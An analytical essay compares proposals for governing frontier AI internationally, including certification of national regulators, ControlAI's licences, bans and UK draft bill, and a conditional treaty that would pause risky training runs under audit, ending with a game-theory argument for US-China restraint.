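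Trager and colleagues add that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for audits, because aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and they credit much of the gain to national regulators, airlines and airports. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies of possible models for AI, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz write that bureaucracy and politics among ICAO's 193 members slow its response to urgent safety problems. ICAO also rests on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, so its record isn't evidence that a body could audit states without one.

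The International Maritime Organization audits governments against its shipping standards but cannot enforce them. Ports do so by detaining or turning away ships from states that have fallen out of compliance. Trager and colleagues use this case to show that audits can influence governments when others act on the findings. But port inspectors can also board a ship to inspect it, whereas an official cannot tell from talking to a model whether a foreign regulator examined it properly.

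The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is the best precedent for working without a treaty. It has no legal status, yet its recommendations have spread across 200 economies, as Julia Morse notes in the Microsoft volume. FATF also assesses against eleven defined outcomes whether authorities carry out their rules, and Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to do something similar. They report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures show that governments changed their rules but not whether crime fell.

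In February 2026 FATF put Kuwait and Papua New Guinea on its "grey list" of states with weak controls. According to *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026), it urged both to strengthen their supervision of high-risk institutions, among other things. Ibekaku-Nwagwu (2026), in *FATF February 2026 Plenary*, sees a wider shift in which proof of enforcement counts for more than reforms on paper.

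### A large training run in a certified state

Suppose a company in a certified state plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Under the three-licence version, the company needs one licence for itself and another for the project, and the data centre needs its own. Before training starts, the company sends the national regulator a description of its data, training procedure and hardware, and an evaluation of the risks. The regulator then decides whether to approve the project. It can later check that the company used the hardware it named, and it controls the terms of release, including protection against theft of the model's weights.

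The IAIO has no part in this decision. It receives no application, and its staff do not approve individual runs, whereas international inspectors would under MIRI's later draft. It sees the state's laws and information about how the regulator works, and if states have agreed to a chip register, it may know that 10,000 H100s are at the site. It would not normally see the training data or the model.

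The IAIO can detect a weak licensing law, such as one that exempts the country's largest developer, by reading it, and can then withhold the certificate. Poor enforcement is harder to detect. A regulator might have an excellent statute and a respectable budget but still approve every application within a week. Auditors would probably have to read a sample of applications to notice, and the design does not settle how often they would visit or which files they could demand. If a good audit found the problem a year later, the state would lose its certificate, but the model trained under the licence would already exist.

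The sanction is also blunt, because Trager and colleagues would certify only states in full compliance, with no equivalent of FATF's grey list for states that are trying to fix problems. Losing certification would affect a state's careful companies along with its careless ones. That gives the careful ones a reason to lobby for a stricter regulator, but it also gives the IAIO a reason to hesitate before decertifying a state, particularly the United States or China. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, whose regulators matter most.

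### Sovereignty and company secrets

Trager and colleagues argue that certifying states is less intrusive than inspecting companies. Some safety tests require access to a model's internals and training methods. An international inspectorate with that access would learn commercial secrets, and some of its staff might pass them to rival states, as scholars believe happened with nuclear technology at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If a national agency runs the tests, it can act as a "firewall" that keeps those secrets within the country. The government also keeps the power to grant or refuse each licence.

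*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) supports part of this case. Inspections of developers could expose proprietary algorithms and might still fail, since a company can quickly alter or hide software. Inspectors need the host country's consent to enter a data centre, which may give the host time to conceal a violation. The nuclear precedent is also of limited help, because IAEA inspections under the NPT verify the claims of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to enter the leading companies of the leading powers. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, which, like any developer, has an interest in keeping its methods private, but the argument is sound regardless of their involvement.

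Sensitive information can still get past the firewall when the IAIO sets standards. To choose a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO needs to know how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. A company that had just found a tenfold gain in efficiency would not want that known abroad. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's rules for handling national intelligence, which limit access to a few staff bound by nondisclosure agreements. They add that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, but acknowledge that other states would find this less convincing.

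The firewall also hides the regulator's mistakes along with the company's secrets, which is a more serious problem. To judge whether a regulator enforces its rules, auditors have to see some of its cases, and each case they see weakens the protection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of past security agreements, suggests that states may need on-site inspections and access to code and data centres to be sure that others are complying. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, as saying that people might put less trust in a lift inspected by the building's owner. They use the remark to recommend the IAIO's optional monitoring service, but it applies just as well to a government that licenses its country's most valuable company.

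The paper also considers pressing some states to accept foreign monitoring of their firms, and concedes that this would be controversial. Such monitoring would take away much of the sovereignty the design is meant to protect.

The argument about secrets is sound, and so is most of the argument about sovereignty, but protecting both leaves other states knowing less about what happens inside any one company. That trade-off is reasonable where a weak regulator's errors show up gradually, as with bias or fraud, but poor where a single training run could cause a catastrophe, the danger Miotti and Wasil had in mind.

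### Military AI and the missing licences

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They give practical reasons for the exclusion. Private companies lead the field, and in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI against roughly $3 billion from the federal government. Arms control is slow, and civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for military ones. But the exclusion lets the state under audit decide which systems count as civilian. A government could exempt a developer's model from the rules by commissioning it for its intelligence service. Miotti and Wasil's ceiling, by contrast, covers military systems too.

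Trager has since been more cautious about national standards. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call them a promising way to govern how people deploy AI, but less viable where states undercut one another's rules, which they see becoming common. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They consider alternatives, including an international monopoly on advanced AI, and conclude that it is too soon to say which regime is feasible.

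The design also works only if states have licensing systems to certify. In 2023 Trager and colleagues thought domestic regimes combining liability with licensing, or a close substitute, would probably emerge in the coming years. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes a different outcome in the three countries they had named as leaders in AI. The United States relied on evaluation and government procurement, Britain gave the work to a specialised institute, and China added targeted rules without passing a standalone national AI law.

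*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) summarises two federal proposals from mid-2026 that would move the United States closer to a system an IAIO could certify. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, provides for audits of frontier models twice a year and would license the auditors but not the developers. The other proposal provides for audits of very large frontier developers, also twice a year. An IAIO that opened now could audit American supervision, but the United States does not license frontier training.

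### The idea since 2023

The finance precedent has attracted the most later interest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents FATF's peer reviews as a way to harmonise national rules for companies that rent out computing power, again without a formal treaty. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already global. Wagman chaired FATF's Risk Group, so the argument is partly a defence of a familiar system, but it also draws on direct experience of evaluating national compliance. Wagman would have independent panels assess companies as well as states, which removes part of the firewall.

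*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes keeping national regulatory regimes and adding an international agency to harmonise their safeguards and audit compliance. States might in time let the agency's auditors run tests in their data centres. This is a sensible way to deal with lax national regulators, provided that states accept it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies submit their models directly to an American-led standards body, without going through national regulators. They would do so voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and notes that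 China wants a global organisation open to every country. Jurisdictional certification meets that objection fairly well, since a Chinese company would answer to a Chinese regulator. It does not settle who would control the certifying body, and Trager and colleagues leave open whether that body should belong to the United Nations.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing the method, because it grades countries on how they govern AI. For AI agents, a country can earn a middle grade with specific policies alone, but the two highest grades also require regulatory action. Because the grades rest on public information, a regulator could score well by publishing good rules and a few showpiece cases while approving everything else without reading it.

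## ControlAI's plan for national licences and an international treaty

Trager and colleagues let governments design their own licences. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, is more prescriptive. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to stop anyone from building ASI for 20 years.

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. In Phase 1, "Stability", they build international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue project does not undo those controls. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control, including a reliable way to measure intelligence. This order is a problem because the bans in Phase 0 already require somebody to judge how intelligent a system is.

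ControlAI's plan is advice to policymakers, so a state that accepted the licences and ignored the bans would disappoint its allies but would not breach any clause.

### Who would need a licence

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for governments, proposes three licences. The figures here come from that brief, which does not state whether they are the same as those in the 2024 plan.

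A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days on the earlier assumptions. The applicant must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks prove unacceptable. These plans must match the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP need no training licence, although *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, would ban them.

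Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if they operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do. The threshold is much lower than the 1,000 chips that Trager and colleagues suggested. A site just under it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company avoiding licensed sites would have to spread the run over more than thirty unlicensed ones to finish in 90 days. The low threshold makes licensing harder to avoid, but many universities and small cloud firms would also need a licence.

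ControlAI would regulate post-training through an application licence, which covers developers who build on an already licensed model. Approval is automatic if the new application brings no significant gain in capability. But the developer may not know whether the gain is significant until the work is done, and the brief does not explain who decides.

National AI safety institutes, which in most countries only study and test models, would become independent regulators and run the scheme. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds, so it could lower the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation as algorithms improve. It could also order the shutdown of a model or application. The brief would allow only developers who meet "safety requirements" to proceed, but beyond the plans described above it does not define what would count as failing to meet them.

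### Four banned capabilities

ControlAI would also ban four things regardless of model size. The first is AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The second is AI that can escape its designated environment or reach outside networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe. The third is developing or deploying "unbounded" AI, meaning AI without a safety case (a robust argument that the system will not use the capabilities of concern). The fourth is AI that improves or develops other AI systems. A regulator could punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting the systems and pursuing the developers criminally.

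The rule on unbounded AI in effect requires proof of safety, and because it has no compute threshold, it covers far more than the training licence does. Read literally, it would require a safety case for a spam filter. ControlAI surely did not intend that, but the licensing thresholds cannot be used to limit the rule, because the bans are explicitly meant to apply below them.

The ban on AI improving AI drew the most criticism when ControlAI announced *A Narrow Path* online. One reader would have kept the other three conditions but thought this one would be either too unpopular to pass or, if weakened enough to pass, of little use. ControlAI replied that the ban applies only to "found systems", which a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, so programs written by hand are exempt. The reader pointed out that this definition seems to cover ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI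 system, since optimisation produces their weights.

ControlAI's ban on using found systems to improve AIs exempts a very large number of ordinary programs, but it would still cover an engineer who used a language model to debug training code. Developers value this help, so the ban would hinder them considerably. The same help is also a plausible route to the rapid self-improvement that ControlAI fears, so exempting language models would defeat the rule's purpose.

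### What the treaty would add

Under the plan, each state would first have to write the four bans, the licences and a regulator into its own law. The regulator would have to be adequately independent of politicians, and it could stop training runs, revoke licences permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. This independence would be hard to secure in a treaty that needs China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. Requiring that other parties can check the regulator's work would be easier for Beijing to accept and probably more useful to everyone else.

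The treaty would then protect these national laws from repeal. If companies in one country keep to the licence conditions and companies in another do not, the first country will come under pressure to repeal its law, and Phase 1 is meant to prevent this. The plan also includes GUARD, a joint international project for developing AI. One reader of *A Narrow Path* described the central idea as a Manhattan Project focused on long-term stability, with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over the industry. GUARD therefore faces the same objection about loss of control as MAGIC, the consortium that Miotti and Wasil proposed.

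Under ControlAI's brief, a national board can change the compute thresholds. Boards in different countries could choose different numbers, and a developer could then train wherever the number was highest. Under the brief, the boards' decisions should be "aligned with global safety standards", but no international body has the authority to settle the matter. A treaty would have to make that alignment binding, for example by letting national boards set stricter thresholds than the international one but never looser.

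### From licensing to prohibition

Miotti (2026) makes a simpler demand in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calling an international prohibition "the only solution" and proposing no licences. States would ensure that nobody develops superintelligence on their territory, verify one another's compliance, and deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti wants the United States to enact its own ban and then work with other countries on the treaty.

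The case for verification rests largely on how few companies control the AI chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much power as small cities and satellites can photograph them. Miotti accepts that these advantages are temporary, since better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

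To the objection that rivals will never agree, Miotti responds that sceptics also dismissed nuclear non-proliferation, which has coincided with eighty years without a nuclear attack. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because the NPT let five nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked other countries not to acquire any, whereas a ban on superintelligence would demand the most from the countries leading in AI.

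In September Miotti published a second article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), in TIME, urging governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

The emphasis has moved, but the ban on superintelligence is not new. It was already one of the four prohibitions, and the 2023 treaty also included it. The licence has dropped out, perhaps partly for political reasons, since a campaign can explain a ban in one sentence but needs several pages to explain a three-tier licensing system.

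### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI has drafted a British bill to put this position into law, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the legislation as a first step towards an international agreement. The group published the bill the day before the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it to Parliament on 8 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

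The draft text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* differs from the licensing brief on nearly every point:

| | Licensing brief | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Licence required above 10²⁵ FLOP | No licence; developers must follow precautions set by the minister |
| Data centres | Licence required above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Designated suppliers keep customer records and report their capacity |
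| Superintelligence | Surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Can seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities |
| AI that develops AI | Banned | Banned if the AI works with "material autonomy" |
| Penalties | Loss of licence, deletion, prosecution | Up to life in prison, large fines, destruction of the models |

The definition of superintelligence no longer mentions intelligence and covers any AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A fairly narrow hacking system might qualify. Other texts from the same year define the term differently. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* refers to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international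 stability". In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that are able to disempower humanity. Requiring a system only to match people sets a far lower bar than most uses of the word.

The bill provides for monitoring three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. Resources are measurable inputs, and the minister's list must include compute. Skills are capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, and the list must include cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, and the list must include automated AI research.

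The drafting on automated research is clearly better than that on "found systems". An AI works with material autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. An engineer could therefore use a language model to write code for an experiment that a colleague had approved, but a system that chose and ran its own experiments overnight would be illegal. However, the bill does not specify how careful the approval must be. Its definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the bill has no such rule for research, so a manager who approved every proposal without reading it might keep a laboratory within the law.

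ControlAI's plan includes penalties, which Miotti and Wasil's treaty lacked. Deliberately working to develop superintelligence is an offence, as is work done with reckless disregard for the risk of developing it. Individuals face up to life in prison, and companies face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court must also order the forfeiture of the models, data, code and hardware involved, and normally their destruction. The offences also apply to the Crown, so government laboratories do not get the kind of exemption that Trager and colleagues allow for military work.

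Under the bill, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a British researcher could lawfully do work in another country that would be an offence at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to apply their prohibitions to their nationals abroad, and a treaty modelled on it would require Britain to amend the resulting Act.

Under the bill, the minister "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide ban, but would not break the law by trying and failing. The minister must also hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually on the negotiations. The provisions on the agreement's contents are advisory. They state that it "should" include a ban binding all parties, controls on precursors, verification and enforcement, a way for other states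 to join, and measures to induce them to. They mention neither national licensing nor an international body.

The bill also does not require the government to make declarations to other states. Computing suppliers that the minister designates must record who uses their computing power, how much and for what purpose, and regularly report their capacity and largest customers to the government. The minister may share information from the annual report with other governments but does not have to.

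The bill is very unlikely to pass. Private members' bills rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back this one, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Banning a capability nobody can predict

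Both versions of ControlAI's policy depend on what a model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it. Even a perfect definition of superintelligence would not help an official decide whether to stop a training run when there is no model to test.

Miotti does not dispute that future AI capabilities cannot be predicted precisely. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* list this problem among the subjects discussed. In the June article, Miotti adds that developers can test their systems without knowing how they work. Miotti treats this uncertainty as a reason for prohibition, because a company that cannot predict its model's capabilities cannot promise that the model will be safe.

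The licensing scheme addresses the objection by using compute to decide who must apply and capabilities to decide what is forbidden. The regulator therefore learns of a training run before it starts and can require shutdown procedures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports this division, describing compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. The weak point, as a reader of *A Narrow Path* noted, is that monitoring large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms. The board can lower its threshold in response, but only after someone has noticed those improvements.

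The safety case is a bolder answer because it makes uncertainty count against the developer. A company may not build a system if it cannot explain why the system will not use a dangerous capability. Strict enforcement would stop the leading companies at once, since nobody can yet give confident assurance about their models, but a lenient regulator could treat the safety case as paperwork. The rule has force only if regulators are willing to refuse the most valuable companies in their countries, and the brief gives them no standard to cite when they do.

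The bill instead punishes conduct. The minister must prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for precursor skills, and a developer can know in advance whether it is following them. Failing to follow them is normally enough to prove recklessness if the failure is connected to the risk. This is a sensible way to write a criminal law about something unpredictable. Criminal law already treats dangerous driving similarly, without asking whether the driver foresaw the crash.

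The offence's trigger is a problem because the bill presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever someone's work produces a "material" improvement in a precursor skill, and hacking ability tends to improve as models get better at programming. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its cyberattack capabilities, and a company that trained a similar model in Britain under the bill would face this presumption, though a prosecutor would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The bill also defines a material improvement as a meaningful increase in the system's own capacity without naming a baseline, and a model trained from scratch starts with no skills.

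The bill treats deliberate improvement of a precursor skill more harshly still. Work designed to produce a material gain in such a skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm that trained an AI to break into its clients' networks, to find weaknesses before criminals did, would appear to risk the bill's heaviest penalties.

ControlAI softens the bill's offences with a self-reporting scheme for accidents, open to developers who took the prescribed measures. The minister has six months from the Act's passage to set up the scheme, but the offences take effect after three. Taking the prescribed measures is not a complete defence, because a court must also consider whether the developer could have foreseen the risk and whether it ignored warnings. A careful British laboratory might therefore learn only at trial whether its precautions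 had been enough, whereas a licence would give it an official decision before it started a training run.

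## Treaties that allow frontier training under audit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in March 2025, would let developers start training runs without the regulator's approval that a licensing law requires. Public bodies would test the largest models during training, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to stop the work.

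Scholefield and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that first proposed the idea in a 2024 article for TIME. According to its announcement of the full proposal, the treaty is mainly meant to stop people losing control of AI, and does not address mass unemployment, extreme inequality or the geopolitical risks of a superintelligence that does what its owners want. The provisions also cover malicious use. They are a short list of recommendations, so much of the legal wording would still have to be written.

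### What the earlier proposals agreed on

Scholefield and colleagues built the treaty from a review of proposals published since 2023. Most of these would regulate models above a threshold of training compute, which ranges from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's proposal to 10²⁵ FLOP in the campaign group PauseAI's.

Researchers who distrust compute as a measure of risk have suggested adding other measures, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the quality of the training data, or expected capabilities. The review records practical objections to all of these. Parameter count tends to rise with training compute anyway and is harder to monitor, and there is no standard way to measure data quality. PauseAI's threshold includes capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's, but the group accepts that these are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce.

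The proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. Luca Righetti, whose argument the review summarises, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and finds current tests poorly suited to that. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti would design tests by working back from the evidence that would persuade a government to act, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon.

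Researchers also disagree about whether to seek a treaty. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect short-term progress to come from nonbinding agreements, with different groups of states joining different initiatives. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty because harm from AI would cross borders and competition could lead states to neglect safety. They concede that governments may act only after something has gone wrong, so they propose that companies report harmful incidents now to build support for stricter rules.

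They rank customs records and financial intelligence as the most feasible verification methods, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections, and finally mechanisms built into the chips. The easier methods mostly show where the chips are. To learn what a company is doing with them, other states would need inspections or special hardware, or would have to trust the host government's auditors.

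### From the threshold to a pause

The treaty leaves the compute threshold to a network of national AI safety institutes, which would set it, decide how to calculate it and revise it. The network could also add other measures. A company that exceeds the threshold would face audits, not prosecution, so setting it a little too low would only waste some money and time.

The institutes would still have to set a threshold their staff could handle. At 10²¹ FLOP, anyone who ran a single H100 for a month would need an audit, and the institutes could not keep up. At 10²⁵ FLOP, on the earlier assumptions, audits would be required only from about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days, so the institutes would have far fewer developers to watch.

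Suppose they choose 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company plans to use 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The treaty would work roughly as follows.

1. The company rents the chips from a cloud provider, which must check who its customer is and report, as far as it can, how much compute the customer uses.
2. Private auditors, whom the authorities have accredited, examine the company's security and governance.
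3. Training starts. At intervals that the institutes approve, an institute or another public body tests the unfinished model.
4. The institute may also ask for a safety case to show that the risks stay below a set level.
5. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must ensure that the company pauses its development.

The provisions don't fix the timing of the security and governance audits, but the audits make most sense before the training run, since a thief could steal the model's weights at any point during it. The governance audit would cover procedures for assessing risk and "safety culture", a nuclear industry term for treating safety as an organisation's overriding priority. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency assess safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff about their attitudes to risk. The interviews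 may be informative because employees often know of problems that no document mentions.

To test the models, the public evaluators would need "grey or white box" access. Ordinary users have black-box access, meaning they type in questions and read the answers. White-box access can include the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further. Stein and colleagues, whom the review cites, argue that only public auditors with security clearances should run tests that need such access.

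The company in the example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days. The treaty does not specify whether auditing begins then or when training starts. Auditing from the start of training is better, because a company could otherwise train for a month before any public body looked at the model. The company knows its planned total in advance, and a test on day one would give the institute a baseline for later ones.

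### Who orders the pause

The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development". Its recommendations give them less authority, because the institutes determine whether the risk is unacceptable but states "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement, including pauses. The two passages are consistent if the institutes' finding binds the government. Otherwise the institutes only give advice, which a president or prime minister can reject.

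This difference matters politically because an institute would most likely find an unacceptable risk in the most capable model, which will often belong to the country's most valuable company and may have military uses. The treaty would also "ideally" cover military and government models. A government that had just spent billions on such a model would have a strong incentive to ask its institute for another round of tests.

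To join, a state would have to pass laws requiring developers above the threshold to admit auditors and show them the model's internals. It would also have to accredit private auditors, make cloud providers check and report on their customers, track sales of AI chips (for instance through reports by buyers and sellers), and allow inspections of data centres. It would have to give an agency the power to halt a training run, ideally on the institutes' finding alone. The provisions do not mention penalties or oblige states to declare training runs to one another. Cloud providers would report to "a designated authority", which could be a national office.

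Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. The tests themselves would probably stay national. Citing Marta Ziosi and others, they explain that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results. The American government would rely on Chinese testers for Chinese models, and the Chinese government would rely on American testers for American models. As with Trager and colleagues' firewall, outsiders could not easily see whether a national regulator did its job.

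### What counts as unacceptable risk

The provisions contain two tests that can conflict. Under the first, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The second triggers the pause if the institutes "determine" that a model does pose one. Suppose a model answers difficult virology questions, and its testers cannot tell whether it would help a novice make a weapon. The company should stop under the first test, because the testers are not convinced that the model is safe, but it may continue under the second, because they have not determined that the model is dangerous.

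Many frontier models would probably fall into this gap, since evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. Rewording a test question can significantly change a model's result, and nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. If the institutes had to be convinced that a model was safe, the treaty would come close to ControlAI's ban on AI without a safety case, and might halt the leading companies at once. If they had to determine that it was dangerous, training would continue until they did. The Existential Risk Observatory describes the proposal as a pause for when institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable, so the more lenient reading is probably intended. Negotiators should make the choice explicit, because it largely decides how strict the treaty is.

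Neither test gives a level of risk. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor's core be damaged less than once in 10,000 years. Across 100 reactors, that means at most about one such accident per century. Engineers can estimate the figure because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. AI researchers have no comparable failure rates for a model that does not exist yet, so a safety case that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would rest mostly on judgement.

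The nuclear figure is also too high for the treaty's main concern, loss of control over AI. Such a loss could harm everyone, while a damaged reactor can harm a region, so a sensible limit would have to be much lower. How much of that risk to accept is more a political question than a technical one, and the institutes' staff have no special standing to answer it. It would be better for the state parties to agree on the limit and for the institutes to judge whether a given model exceeds it.

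A pause also applies to one model at a time. If the institutes halted a company's model, a competitor six months behind could go on training until its own tests went badly. This seems fair to the competitor, but the leading developer would stop first while the others caught up.

### AI safety institutes in 2026

The treaty assigns the institutes work well beyond what they have done so far. Scholefield and colleagues count institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China has no official institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that between them do similar work. The treaty needs China, but Beijing would have to create an institute or choose one of the five before China could join the network.

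The best precedent for the tests came in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 shortly before their release. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes did not test the models at intervals during training. The tests show that two governments' testers can work together on the same model, but not that either government could get access if a company refused.

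Most countries probably could not compel developers to undergo audits under existing law, since Schwab and colleagues found no duty to undergo evaluation in the jurisdictions they surveyed outside the European Union. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate large models and, as a last resort, restrict or withdraw them, but that power covers models on the market, not training runs.

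The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes strengthening it into the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety, within a national framework based on the emerging consensus in state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises this blueprint for listing obligations without explaining that they must be met in order and depend on unstated prerequisites. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same problem. Before an institute can halt a training run, somebody has to write the test standards, train and accredit the auditors, and pass a law that gives them access to the companies. A state that ratified the treaty before doing this would be obliged to pause dangerous models without being able to identify them.

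Private auditors have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' claims about safety and security. It is a good argument for audits, but also a warning that the auditing profession the treaty relies on is still young.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. The group wants Congress to pass a federal framework, which gives it a reason to stress how improvised these steps were. Even so, the steps suggest that an American pause is politically possible. But they applied to the deployment of models rather than to development, which the treaty would pause, and the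 White House could reverse them as easily as it took them.

To be effective, evaluators need independence, information, money and "clout to enforce decisions", according to the summary of Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026) on the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page of Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The treaty would give the institutes plenty of information through access to the models' internals. It doesn't address their budgets or protect their directors from dismissal, and it leaves enforcement of their decisions to their governments.

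### Whether restraint is rational for both sides

A treaty that needs both the United States and China has to give each a reason to join. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the first half of a two-part argument published in November 2026, the lawyers Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

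Many people would expect game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to give the opposite answer. In its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Restraint becomes rational if a government would rather hold back alongside its rival than race ahead alone. It might feel that way if it feared losing control of its own AI. Suppose a government scores the four possible outcomes like this, purely for illustration:

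| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 8 | 1 |
| It races | 6 | 3 |

Holding back is better if the rival also holds back, by 8 to 6, and racing is better if the rival races, by 3 to 1. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 8p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than one half.

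Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both rational here, but two governments that distrust each other will end up racing even though both would prefer to stop. Shlomit Wagman, a former FATF official, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. A workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and would not need the two countries to trust each other.

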